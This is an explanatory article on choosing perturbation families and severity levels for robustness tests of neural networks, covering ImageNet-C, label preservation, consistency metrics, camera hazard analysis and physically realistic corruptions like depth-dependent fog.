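# Choosing Perturbations and Severity Levels for Robustness Tests of Neural Networks

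## Testing a trained network on deliberately altered inputs

A perturbation test measures how much worse a trained neural network performs when testers deliberately alter its inputs. They add noise to a photograph, blur it, draw fog over it or rotate it by a few degrees, then count how often the network still gives the right answer. Engineers run these tests because the images and sounds that networks receive in cars, clinics and telephones are worse than the ones they were trained on. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the usual design with ImageNet-C, a standard set of test photographs with each one degraded in 75 ways.

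### Clean accuracy and its limits

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. To train a neural network as a classifier, engineers show it many examples labelled with the right answers and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs match them. They then measure it on a test set, which contains labelled examples that were not used in training. The best-known image collection is ImageNet, in which each photograph shows one of 1,000 kinds of object. It has 1,281,167 photographs for training and 50,000 for testing, according to *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025). A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs it gets right.

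Test photographs usually come from the same source as the training photographs, so clean accuracy measures performance on more inputs of the same kind. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* that a model trained on one hospital's images may do badly on images from another hospital with different equipment, although doctors move between the two without trouble. A difference like this, which arises in the world rather than being produced by an algorithm, is called a natural shift.

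Error figures that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019 show that ResNet-50, a widely used image network, classified about 76% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, but only about 39% of altered ones, averaged over all the alterations. Its accuracy was roughly 68% when only the brightness changed and 23% under impulse noise, which scatters stray coloured dots over the picture. AlexNet, an older and weaker network, classified 56.5% of clean images and about 21% of altered ones correctly. ResNet-50 was more accurate on both, but its accuracy fell by about 37 percentage points, compared with 35 for AlexNet.

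Networks with higher accuracy on clean images tended to do better on degraded ones too, but clean accuracy does not reliably rank two similar networks. DenseNet-121 made more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%) but did better on ImageNet-C.

Later systems have a similar weakness. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and reply in words. On a sample of 869 multiple-choice questions, the models scored between 85% and 91% with clean pictures. The pictures were then altered in 133 ways, and the worst of the 133 alterations for each model lowered its score by 26 to 34 points. Molmo2-8B fell from 88.4% to 54.5% in its worst case, while it scored 40.0% with no picture. The clean scores did not show which alterations would cause large drops. Most mild alterations did little harm,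 and depending on the model, 64% to 90% of them lowered the score by a point or less.

### The basic terms

A perturbation is a deliberate change to a test input, made to see whether the system still performs. All changes of one kind, such as Gaussian noise or rotation, form a perturbation family, and one or more parameters set the strength of each change, such as the spread of the noise or the angle of rotation. A severity level is a numbered strength within a family that corresponds to a fixed parameter setting. The levels a tester uses for a family make up its severity grid. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) reduces this to two terms, type for the mechanism of the damage and level for its strength.

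Common corruptions are perturbations that imitate ordinary degradation, such as noise, blur, weather and file compression, without targeting any particular model. They must be label-preserving, meaning that the correct answer stays the same after the change. For example, a photograph of a frog should still be labeled "frog" after fog is added.

Corruption robustness is then the average accuracy over a stated set of corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich define it for a classifier $f$, a set of corruption functions $C$ and a distribution $D$ of labelled inputs:

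$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

The formula applies a corruption $c$ to an input $x$ and compares the classifier's answer, $f(c(x))$, with the correct label $y$. The probability $\mathbb{P}$ that the two agree, over all inputs, is the accuracy under that corruption, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages this accuracy over the corruptions in $C$. Without $c$, the probability would be the clean accuracy. The 2019 paper has a bracket out of place, but Wang and colleagues print the formula as above. They also state explicitly that the training data must contain none of the corruptions in $C$.

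### Average case and worst case

Much research on robustness concerns a different quantity. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that someone computes in order to make a particular model fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich write adversarial robustness as

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change that the attacker adds to the input, $\|\delta\|_p$ measures its size, and $b$ is a small budget that the size must stay under. The formula takes the minimum instead of the average, so only the most damaging change within the budget counts. As written, it uses one $\delta$ for all inputs. In practice attackers also compute a separate $\delta$ for each input, and *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) includes both kinds of attack in its tests of speech recognition.

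If a network classifies a picture correctly under 99 out of 100 possible changes, the picture gets an average score of 0.99 and a worst-case score of 0. Which score is useful depends on whether someone will search for the change that causes the error, as an attacker trying to get past a filter would. Fog isn't chosen to cause errors, so someone who needs to know how a camera system copes with bad weather learns little from the worst case over invisible pixel changes.

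Good results against adversarial attacks do not guarantee good results on ordinary corruptions, or the reverse. Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, applied 15 corruptions to images of handwritten digits and found that several published adversarial defences made networks markedly worse at classifying the corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence attackers had already broken still cut a network's instability under small ordinary changes by about 40%. These findings come from different data and different defences, so they do not settle how the two kinds of robustness are related, but they are reason enough to measure them separately.

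### How Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C consists of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs after algorithmic damage of 15 types, which fall into four groups.

| Group | Types | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light; the discrete nature of light; bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | A lens out of focus; a frosted window; a fast-moving camera; a camera rushing towards the object |
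| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Falling snow; ice crystals on a lens or window; fog; changes in daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Lighting and object colour; stretching of small regions; enlargement of a low-resolution image; lossy file storage |

Each type of corruption comes at five severity levels, which gives 75 altered versions of every photograph and 3.75 million images in total. The mildest damage is barely noticeable, and the most severe nearly destroys the picture. Where they could, Hendrycks and Dietterich also varied the damage within a level, so that each photograph has its own fog cloud. To calculate the overall score, the mean corruption error (mCE), they divided a model's error on each type by AlexNet's error on that type and then averaged the results.

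The definition weights each corruption by roughly how often it occurs in the world, but the mCE weights all 15 types equally, so frosted glass counts as much toward the score as a change in daylight.

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a fixed benchmark so that researchers could not change the target or report only the corruptions on which their own method did well. A fixed benchmark makes it tempting to train specifically for the test, so they took two precautions. First, they supplied four more corruption types for use during development, one for each group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation. Second, they restricted training. In an early version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), they barred training on any of the 75 corruptions. In the 2019 version, they only discourage it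 and say that researchers who do it should state so clearly. Training on other distortions, such as uniform noise, is allowed.

The rule against training on the test corruptions matters because the 15 types stand in for all the kinds of damage that the test leaves out. Earlier experiments found that training a network on one type of blur did not make it cope with other blurs. A network trained on the test corruptions can therefore score well and still fail on an unfamiliar one. Not all researchers follow the rule. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) uses ImageNet-C and its successors only for testing. *AR2* (2025), which describes a method for repairing networks, generates its repair images with the same corruption types as the test set, at level 3, and then reports results over all five levels. Its scores therefore measure how well a network handles familiar types of damage, which is easier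 than handling unfamiliar ones.

The same 2019 paper introduced a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, for changes so small that a picture remains of high quality. It turns each validation photograph into sequences of more than 30 frames using ten kinds of change, such as sliding the picture sideways a pixel at a time. The flip probability is the share of pairs of neighbouring frames for which the network's top answer differs (for noise, each frame is compared with the clean first frame instead). When the picture was gradually rescaled, ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed its answer in 15.6% of these pairs. Flip probability doesn't measure correctness, so a network that gave the same wrong answer to every frame would have a perfect flip probability of zero.

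### Why the design spread to other data

ImageNet-C is easy to imitate because its method needs only a labelled test set and functions that alter an input without changing its label, so nobody has to collect or label new data. The alterations do not depend on the model, so the same altered set can test every system. Each altered input also has an unaltered original, as Wang and colleagues point out, so a tester can attribute any loss of accuracy to the alteration. Recordings and photographs from the field lack this advantage. Shah and colleagues note that crowdsourced speech mixes cheap microphones, background noise and mispronunciation in unknown amounts, so a tester cannot tell which of them caused a poor score. They add that speech developers had been testing on different collections, which made their results hard to compare.

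*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019), one of the first copies, appeared within months. It applied the same 15 corruption types, five severity levels, four development types and training rule to three datasets for object detection, the task of finding and naming every object in a scene. A standard detector, Faster R-CNN, kept about 60% of its clean score on the fairly simple images of PASCAL VOC and 33% on Cityscapes, whose street scenes contain many small objects. The corruptions were the same, so the loss depends on the original images and task as well as on the corruption.

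Tests on other kinds of data keep the grid of alteration types and severity levels but use different functions to alter the inputs. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition Against Common Corruptions* (2022) has 75 altered versions of a set of three-dimensional shapes. *SNAP-UQ* (2025) increases the severity of alterations to spoken commands from 1 to 5 by raising the noise relative to the voice and lengthening the echo. *AVROBUSTBENCH* (Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2025) alters the picture and sound of a video together, again with 15 types at five levels. One of the tested models, UAVM, fell from about 66% accuracy on clean clips to 27% at level 5.

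Researchers who copy ImageNet-C's corruption functions have not always been careful about what those functions imitate. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026) relies on a medical benchmark with seven corruption types, all of which are on the ImageNet-C list. One of them, zoom blur, imitates a camera moving quickly towards its subject, which seems to have no equivalent in taking a chest X-ray. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024), in *MedMNIST-C*, instead designed separate corruptions for each of nine kinds of medical image.

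Whatever the data, the tester has to decide which families of perturbations to include, which severity levels to use, and how to combine the results. A family left out of the test cannot lower the score, however badly the system would handle it. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5 of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object, while *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* uses only level 5, so their ImageNet-C results describe quite different conditions. An average can hide a rare but large drop in accuracy. Molmo2-8B lost more than a tenth of its clean accuracy in only six of the 133 settings that Saxena and colleagues tried, but it lost 34 points in the worst of them.

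## Changes that should leave the right answer as it was

To score a classifier on altered photographs, a tester needs to know the right answer for each one, but usually nobody has checked the altered versions. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is anything that supplies the correct output for a given input. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) describes the usual workaround, which is to start from an input with a known label, change it a little and keep the label. ImageNet-C, for instance, takes all its labels from the original photographs.

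Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, have a notation that makes the assumption explicit. They write $\mathcal{O}(x)$ for the class that people would assign to an input $x$, and $\mathcal{O}(x)=\bot$ if people cannot assign any class. A perturbation $c$ is then label-preserving for $x$ when

$$\mathcal{O}(c(x))=\mathcal{O}(x)=y$$

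The test compares the network's answer with $y$, so if the change has altered the right answer, it counts the new right answer as an error and $y$ as correct.

The original label also has to be right. *SwordBench* dropped the whole MetaShift photograph collection because some pictures did not show the animal named in the label. Every altered copy of such a picture would have the same wrong label.

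### Staying the same, moving in a direction, staying within a tolerance

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presented CheckList, a method and software tool for testing programs that process language. In one type of test, the invariance test, the tester changes the input in a way that should not affect the output. For example, if the tester replaces "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline, the program's judgement of the tweet's sentiment should stay the same. Google's commercial sentiment program failed 20.8% of these location tests and 10.2% of tests that swapped two neighbouring letters to imitate a typing error.

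In a directional test, the output should move in a stated direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its predicted sentiment more positive. Google's program failed 34.6% of tests that added negative phrases. The expected result can also be a particular answer. Two duplicate questions about the population of England should no longer be labeled duplicates if one is changed to ask about Turkey. When Ribeiro and colleagues changed a name in only one of two questions, two research models wrongly labeled the pair as duplicates in 35.1% and 30.1% of cases. Directional tests can catch a program that ignores its input, which would pass every invariance test.

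A tolerance is the amount a model's output may change before a test counts a failure. CheckList's test with negative phrases counts a failure only if the sentiment score rises by more than 0.1. For two research models, Ribeiro and colleagues treated a probability of positive sentiment between 1/3 and 2/3 as neutral. A rise from 0.66 to 0.67 therefore changes the label from neutral to positive, while a rise from 0.70 to 0.95 leaves it unchanged. A test that compares labels would fail the first change and pass the second, and a test with a tolerance of 0.1 would do the opposite. The size of the tolerance has to be chosen for the application. For a program that outputs a steering angle, it would depend on how much error the car can handle.

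*Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's changes to large language models. Rewording a sentence needs more care than swapping two letters, because a paraphrase can easily change its meaning.

### Label preservation, realism and recognisability

Testers sometimes call a perturbation "valid" without saying whether they mean label preservation, realism or recognisability. Realism means the altered input could occur where people use the system. Recognisability means a person can still answer. Riccio and Tonella use only recognisability to define a valid input, which is one that a human can confidently assign a label from the task's list. They point out that a digitally modified dog may look very unrealistic and still be recognisable as an animal.

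The three properties come apart in every direction:

| Altered input | Right answer unchanged? | Could it occur? | Can a person answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog with a small patch of random pixels | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| House number 5 changed into an ordinary-looking 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Street with a pedestrian behind dense fog | Yes, the pedestrian is there | Yes | No |
| Handwritten 3 turned into an odd-looking 5 | No | Unlikely | Yes |
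| Photograph of a dog cropped to bare lawn | No | Yes | No |
| Frog buried under heavy artificial noise | Yes, it is still a picture of a frog | Hardly | No |

The answers for the pedestrian and the frog depend on what "the right answer" means. If it means what the scene contained, the label stays correct under any amount of fog. If it means what a person would say on seeing the altered picture, as in the notation of Tramèr and colleagues, the label stops being correct once nobody can make out the object. ImageNet-C follows the first meaning in practice, because it keeps the original label even at the severity level that nearly destroys the picture.

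### Four hard cases

A handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9, but a 0 or an 8 keeps its label, as does a 6 rotated by ten degrees. Whether rotation preserves the right answer therefore depends on the input, the angle and the task. A tester who uses one range of angles for all ten digits has to limit it to angles that preserve every digit's label, or else leave some digits out of the larger rotations. If the program's task is to report which way up a page lies, a quarter turn changes the right answer even for an 8.

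Cropping can remove the labelled object. A photograph labelled "dog" may show only grass after the crop, or grass and a tennis ball, which would make "tennis ball" a correct answer. For a detector, which lists the objects in a picture with their positions, the tester can correct the expected list by deleting objects that left the frame and recomputing the positions of the rest. The crop is then a directional test with a known result. The tester can't make this correction for a classifier with a single label per photograph unless somebody has recorded where the object was.

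In fog, the right answer could reasonably be either what is in the scene or what the image shows. If a pedestrian is in the road, the original label matters for safety, because a car that drives on will hit them. But the pixels may no longer contain any trace of the person, so any classifier could only guess. Marking the network wrong is then fair as a measure of the whole camera system in that weather, but not of the network's skill at reading images. The car should slow down, and a test that only allows the answers "pedestrian" and "not pedestrian" can't give credit for that.

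For medical images, even the choice of perturbation family is doubtful. Low contrast in a holiday photograph usually comes from the light, but brightness in a CT scan depends on how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays. An early stroke may show only as a slight loss of contrast between two kinds of brain tissue. Lowering the contrast of the whole scan can therefore erase the sign of disease, or make a healthy scan look more like a diseased one. A mild reduction may be harmless, but the tester needs a radiologist to judge how far contrast can be lowered.

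### Why a small change is not always a safe one

Limiting the size of a change does not guarantee that the right answer stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues took 100 handwritten digits and looked for small alterations that would make people change their answer. They made some alterations by hand and others with an automatic method, which found a similar-looking digit of another class and copied parts of the difference into the original. They counted an alteration as successful when more than 70% of human labellers agreed on a new label. When no pixel could change by more than 0.3, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the automatic method succeeded for 21% of the digits. At a limit of 0.4, it succeeded for 37%, and the handmade alterations succeeded for 88%.

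They then tested these digits on a network that provably kept the original label for 87% of test digits under any pixel changes within the 0.4 limit. It agreed with people on 60% of the automatically altered digits and 12% of the handmade ones. The guarantee was sound, but it also covered altered digits whose correct label had changed. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) had already described this fault, in which a network is too insensitive to changes that matter for the task.

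A better measure of a perturbation's size would not solve the problem in general. If a distance placed every picture closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class, one could classify any new picture perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task. In their example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the picture by the same measured amount as random noise that leaves the goldfinch plainly visible.

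The noise in that example also limits how far the result applies to ordinary tests. Tramèr and colleagues searched for alterations that change the class, so their finding is strongest as evidence against claims about the worst case over a whole range of changes.

### Agreement with an earlier answer is not accuracy

Some tests avoid the original label by comparing the network with itself, as the flip probability of ImageNet-P does. Hendrycks and Dietterich write the general form, for perturbations $\varepsilon$ from a set $\mathcal{E}$, as

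$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{E}}\left[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(\varepsilon(x))=f(x)\big)\right]$$

The test doesn't require labelled data, and Ribeiro and colleagues ran it on unlabelled airline tweets. If the change preserves the label and only one answer is right, a network that changes its answer must have been wrong on at least one of the two inputs. A network that keeps its answer may have been right on both or wrong on both.

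Let $a$ be the clean accuracy, $s$ the share of inputs on which the answer stays the same, and $p$ the accuracy on altered inputs. Then, as long as the labels survive,

$$a+s-1\ \le\ p\ \le\ 1-|a-s|$$

The lower limit holds because the alteration changes a share $1-s$ of all answers, so at most that share can go from right to wrong. The upper limit holds because at most the same share can go from wrong to right. A network with 60% clean accuracy and 95% agreement therefore gets between 55% and 65% of the altered inputs right, which means it is wrong on at least 35% of them despite its high consistency.

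The opposite mismatch, in which many answers change but accuracy does not, is easier to overlook. A network that scores 80% both before and after a perturbation may have changed its answer on as many as 40% of the inputs, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right.

Networks can rank differently on the two measures. On ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich report a mean corruption error of 88.9 for VGG-19 and 84.7 for ResNet-18, so VGG-19 makes more mistakes. But on ImageNet-P, VGG-19 changes its answers less often, at 66.9% of AlexNet's rate compared with 72.8% for ResNet-18. Part of this difference in ranking may come from the images, because ImageNet-P uses much milder changes than ImageNet-C.

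Even two measures of agreement can conflict. Adding batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales signals inside a network, lowered VGG-19's corruption error to 81.6 and slightly reduced its rate of changed answers, to 65.1. But the network's list of its five most likely classes changed more than before. Whether the new network counts as steadier therefore depends on whether the tester cares only about the top answer or shows users all five.

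### Asking people, and asking a filter

Showing people the altered inputs checks the premise directly. Riccio and Tonella did this for five tools that search for altered images that a classifier gets wrong. The tools started from images of a 5 in the handwritten digits and photographed house numbers, and from images of a pizza in ImageNet. Two of the 220 participants looked at each altered image and either chose a class or said that it showed none of the classes. The researchers discarded images on which the two disagreed, including between a quarter and a third of the house numbers.

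People could recognise most of the images, but the original label was often no longer correct. Among house numbers that people could read, only 38% on average still showed a 5. The other 62% were false alarms, because the classifier was correct not to label them 5. One tool, DLFuzz, adds noise to the pixels. Its images kept their label 99% of the time for handwritten digits and 95% for ImageNet, but only 50% for house numbers, which are small, blurry and sometimes include a neighbouring digit. These results would overstate how often an ordinary noise test changes the correct label, because the tools kept only images that the classifier no longer gave the original label, and those are more likely to have really changed. The study used one starting class per dataset and only 20 ImageNet images per tool, so it also cannot show how the rates differ between classes.

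Because such checks are slow, some testers use automatic filters. Riccio and Tonella examined two, both of which use a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it. The network learns from the classifier's training images, so it rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, and the filter rejects any image whose rebuilding error exceeds a threshold. One filter, DAIV, sets the threshold using unrelated images, such as pictures of clothes when the task is to classify digits. The other, SelfOracle, sets it from the spread of errors on training images and a chosen false alarm rate.

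Overall the filters agreed with people 78% of the time, but some of the failures were severe. The two people agreed on 93 handwritten digits made by DeepXplore, a tool that adds patches and lighting effects. DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 they could read and accepted all 18 they had rejected. Many of the readable digits had a grey background, which the training images never have. On ImageNet both filters accepted everything, including images in which people saw no real object.

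A filter of this kind measures resemblance to the training data. That is closer to realism than to recognisability, and it gives little evidence of whether the original label is still correct. The filter is particularly unsuitable for corruption tests, which are meant to present inputs unlike the training data, because it may reject a recognisable photograph for being foggy.

### Leaving out the hardest level

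The easiest check is to look at the images and drop a severity level that seems too strong. *SwordBench* measures how well editing a vision model's internal representation removes a chosen feature, such as a watermark or the effect of noise. It uses pairs of clean and corrupted images, made with ImageNet-C's corruption functions. The researchers dropped level 5, where the damage often hides the object, and ran their main tests on two kinds of noise at level 4. Accuracy for CLIP, one of the models, had fallen furthest at level 5. The paper supports the decision with example images and describes no test with people.

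The decision is reasonable for that purpose, because an edit cannot recover an object that the noise has wiped out. But Hendrycks and Dietterich observe that fog often obscures an object's class more than a change in brightness does, so removing the same level for every type of corruption also discards pictures that people could still recognize.

One objection to leaving out hard cases is that it inflates models' scores. If a network scores 70%, 65%, 55%, 40% and 20% at the five severity levels, its average is 50%, but dropping the last level raises the average to 57.5%. The people who choose which levels to drop often have an interest in the result, and the level that looks unfair to them tends to be the one where their model does worst.

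An error on a picture nobody can read does not show that the network lacks an ability that people have. A correct answer is hardly more informative, since it may come from a lucky guess or from the background. This argument holds only if the evidence that the picture is unreadable comes from people. Using the network's own low score as that evidence is circular, because the test is meant to find pictures that the network gets wrong and people can still read.

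A tester can meet most of the objection by having people judge the images before any model sees them, removing individual images rather than whole severity levels, and publishing the score with and without the removed images. Measuring the severity at which people begin to fail can also help set the levels. The removed images still matter for a system in use, because weather will keep producing images like them, and Riccio and Tonella note that a network returns an answer for any input of the right dimensions, readable or not. For those images, the tester can instead measure how often the system signals that it cannot tell.

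## Choosing which kinds of change to test

Many more kinds of change leave the right answer unchanged than anyone can test. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, note that researchers usually pick the corruptions for a benchmark without an objective rule. Testers copy an existing benchmark, take what an image library offers, or work from the system's domain of use, its past failures or the path that light takes through the camera. Most lists combine several of these approaches.

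### Where a list of families comes from

Copying the types of change from an existing benchmark takes the least work. A test that uses the 15 types in ImageNet-C gives results that other researchers can compare with their own, but it has the same gaps as ImageNet-C. None of those types tilts the picture or puts an obstacle in front of the object, although a car's camera will capture crooked signs and signs behind branches.

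Image libraries have ready-made functions that make it easy to change a picture's brightness, blur it or rotate it, but the settings of these functions are not physical quantities. Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, analysed camera faults to draw up a list of failures, then used libraries to imitate most of them. Their blur function replaces each pixel with the average of a square window around it. They used windows from 1×1 pixels, which leaves the picture unchanged, to 25×25. A lens that is out of focus spreads each point into a disc, not a square. They imitated rain on the lens by laying five transparent pictures of drops over their street photographs. A car detector called FastBox scored between 38% and 87% depending on the picture, so its result for rain depends on the five pictures as well as on the detector.

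Engineers also use library functions to vary training images, so a robustness test may repeat changes the network was trained on. Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness testing of AI systems*, trained two networks on German road signs while randomly cropping the pictures, rotating them by up to 15 degrees and slightly changing their colours. Both networks were then robust on at least 93.9% of signs to rotation, changes of brightness and hue, and Gaussian noise, which was the only one of these changes not used in training.

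Berghoff and colleagues arrived at harder tests by starting from the domain of use. They considered what happens to signs on real roads, where the light changes with the hour and season and people put stickers on signs. One of their tests brightens some parts of the sign and darkens others, because real surfaces reflect light unevenly. Another places a single sticker on the sign and varies its position, size and angle. The networks were much more brittle under uneven brightness than under uniform brightness, and they were not very robust to stickers at all. Both networks were trained with limited resources, and Berghoff and colleagues expect carmakers' systems to do better. The domain of use can also shorten the list of changes to test. Berghoff and colleagues mirrored only signs that mean the same when mirrored, and they point out that operators of border control cameras can standardise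 many conditions that vary on a road.

A tester can also begin with errors the system has already made. Berghoff and colleagues examined the images that their networks misread and found that failures were more common in some conditions, such as direct sunlight and very low brightness. They suggest using such findings to define further tests. Each kind of change chosen this way has already caused errors in some system. But a new camera has no record of failures, and existing records omit errors that nobody noticed.

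### Hazard analysis of a road-sign camera

A more systematic way is to follow the light from its source to the finished file and ask what could go wrong at each step. In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues did this with a hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a method safety engineers use to find weaknesses in complex systems. They divided computer vision into seven locations: light sources, the medium the light crosses (usually air), single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. They described these locations with 52 parameters, such as the intensity of a light source, and combined each parameter with 17 guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "part of". For each combination, they asked what it could mean and what harm it could do.

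The table applies the method to a camera that reads road signs. The rows on sunlight, glare, ghost images and exposure are adapted from examples by Zendel and colleagues, and the other rows use the same guide words in the same way.

| Location and parameter | Guide word | What could happen | Perturbation to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | More | Low sun washes out the sign's colours | Overexposure |
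| Medium, transparency | Less | Fog hides distant signs first | Fog that thickens with distance |
| Object, reflectance | As well as | A wet patch shines on a dull sign | Brightness changed in one area |
| Objects, positions | Part of | A branch covers half the sign | Obstruction |
| Optics, aperture | Where else | Light bouncing between lenses leaves a round ghost image | Lens flare |
| Electronics, exposure | Less | A short exposure at dusk leaves the sign dark | Darkening with noise |
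| Electronics, image data | Other than | A transmission error moves part of the sign | Video coding error |

The team spent a year on the 884 combinations and produced 947 entries, because one combination can have several meanings. According to *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*, the checklist later grew to over 1,000. Nobody can test all of them, so the next step is to remove entries that do not apply. For stereo vision, which estimates distance from two cameras, six experts judged 289 of the 947 relevant and 552 inapplicable, and could not decide on 106 by looking at the existing test data. They then searched three widely used stereo datasets for the relevant hazards. The KITTI street scenes contained the most, with 76, or about a quarter. Many effects of the air, of the sensor and of several light sources acting together were missing from all three.

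To check whether the listed hazards cause errors, Zendel and colleagues outlined the hazardous parts of the images and ran six stereo algorithms. In all 18 pairings of algorithm and dataset, the error rate inside the outlines was between 1.05 and 2.23 times the rate over the whole image. The error rate inside randomly placed boxes of the same size was roughly the same as over the whole image. The KITTI results are less reliable because the true distances are missing for more than half of the pixels. The experiment supports the experts' judgment of which scenes are difficult, but it cannot reveal hazards missing from the list.

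Ceccarelli and Secci used a related method, failure modes and effects analysis, which lists the parts of a system and asks how each can fail. They divided a camera into a lens, a body, a colour filter, an image sensor and a processor that turns the raw signal into a picture. Besides blur and noise, they identified faults that ImageNet-C does not contain, including lens flare, dead pixels and uncorrected chromatic aberration, the coloured fringes that appear because a lens bends colours by different amounts. They applied 130 fault settings to street photographs and measured how well six detectors found cars. Dead pixels did little harm, and the detectors tolerated most scratched and dirty lenses. Flare lowered the score of the detector SqueezeDet+ from 89% to 57%, and even the milder form of chromatic aberration, which adds no blur, lowered FastBox's score from 87% to 23%.

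Not every result from this list measures what its name suggests. To imitate a processor that fails to combine the colour signals, Ceccarelli and Secci produced images with twice the height and width. Four detectors scored zero and another crashed, which Ceccarelli and Secci attribute partly to the size of the images. Their method normally ranks failures by probability and seriousness, but they lacked the reference data to give credible ratings, so the analysis does not include how often each failure occurs.

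Tests on road signs show why the details of a fault matter. *CURE-TSR* (2017), a benchmark of sign images, found that video coding errors did the most damage, lowering accuracy by at least 30% at the mildest severity level. *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (2019) explains that such an error can move a large part of the sign elsewhere in the image. It also found that dirt on the lens could halve detection performance, whereas the car detectors of Ceccarelli and Secci mostly coped with dirt. The position of the dirt probably explains some of this difference. CURE-TSR raised the severity level by laying more dirt patterns over the whole image, and these did not necessarily touch the sign.

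The changes tested also have to suit the system. In *Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Against Camera Failures*, Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2022) applied 13 camera failures in 103 settings to three traffic sign datasets. Classifiers that combined several successive frames were significantly more robust than those that used one. For a classifier that combines frames, a glitch in a single frame should matter less than a lens scratch that affects every frame.

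### What the usual families imitate and what they leave out

Testers usually add noise to a finished, well-lit picture, but camera noise is most visible in low light, when the picture is also dark. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, therefore lower the brightness before adding noise. Camera noise also arises before the picture is processed. Each pixel in a camera records only one colour, and the processor fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels and then applies noise reduction. The remaining noise tends to form blotches, while test noise usually varies independently from pixel to pixel.

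ImageNet-C applies defocus and motion blur evenly across the whole image. In real photos, the amount of blur depends on an object's distance from the camera. In a photo taken from a moving car, a roadside sign blurs more than a tower on the horizon, and focusing on the sign leaves the tower out of focus.

Kar and colleagues reproduce this with a depth map, which records how far away the surface at each pixel is. They imitate defocus by splitting the scene into layers by depth, blurring each layer according to its distance from the one in focus, and recombining them. They imitate motion by turning the picture into a cloud of 3D points, moving a virtual camera through it, filling the gaps that open up behind objects, and combining the views.

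Depth matters even more for fog. ImageNet-C draws fog as random clouds without regard to distance. Kar and colleagues use the standard optical formula:

$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,(1-t(x)),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

Here $R(x)$ is the clean picture at pixel $x$, $A$ is the colour of the light in the fog, $d(x)$ is the distance and $\beta$ is the thickness of the fog. The share of light that gets through, $t(x)$, falls with distance. With $\beta=0.05$ per metre, a sign 10 metres away keeps about 61% of its contrast, and one 50 metres away keeps 8%. Adding the same amount of fog to every pixel would reduce the contrast of both signs equally. The formula assumes that the fog is equally thick everywhere, and it describes only the air, so wet roads and drops on the lens need their own perturbation families.

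Among the digital types, elastic transformation has no obvious physical cause, and Hendrycks and Dietterich describe only what it does to the image. Their list omits errors from sending or compressing video, which may well affect a camera on a vehicle. Kar and colleagues add three such types.

Geometric changes such as rotation, shifting and scaling imitate a camera mounted at an angle or placed somewhere else. Hendrycks and Dietterich include them only in ImageNet-P, in very small steps. Rotating a flat picture imitates a camera rolled to one side fairly well. Sideways camera movement is harder to imitate because it reveals surfaces missing from the original photograph and hides others. Kar and colleagues handle this by rendering new views from a three-dimensional model of the scene, but most photograph collections do not include such models.

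Depth maps are easier to get because a network can estimate them from a single photograph. Kar and colleagues compared corruptions made with estimated and true depth on 1,280 images, and a test network's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.79. To check realism, they produced 200 images with near or far focus in two versions, one using their own method and one using Adobe After Effects, a commercial effects program. The network's errors on these versions had a correlation of 0.80, and ImageNet-C's uniform defocus blur matched After Effects less well. This is good evidence that depth improves defocus blur, but both versions were artificial. Kar and colleagues used After Effects because labelled photographs with real defocus are scarce and expensive. They did not run the same check on fog or motion.

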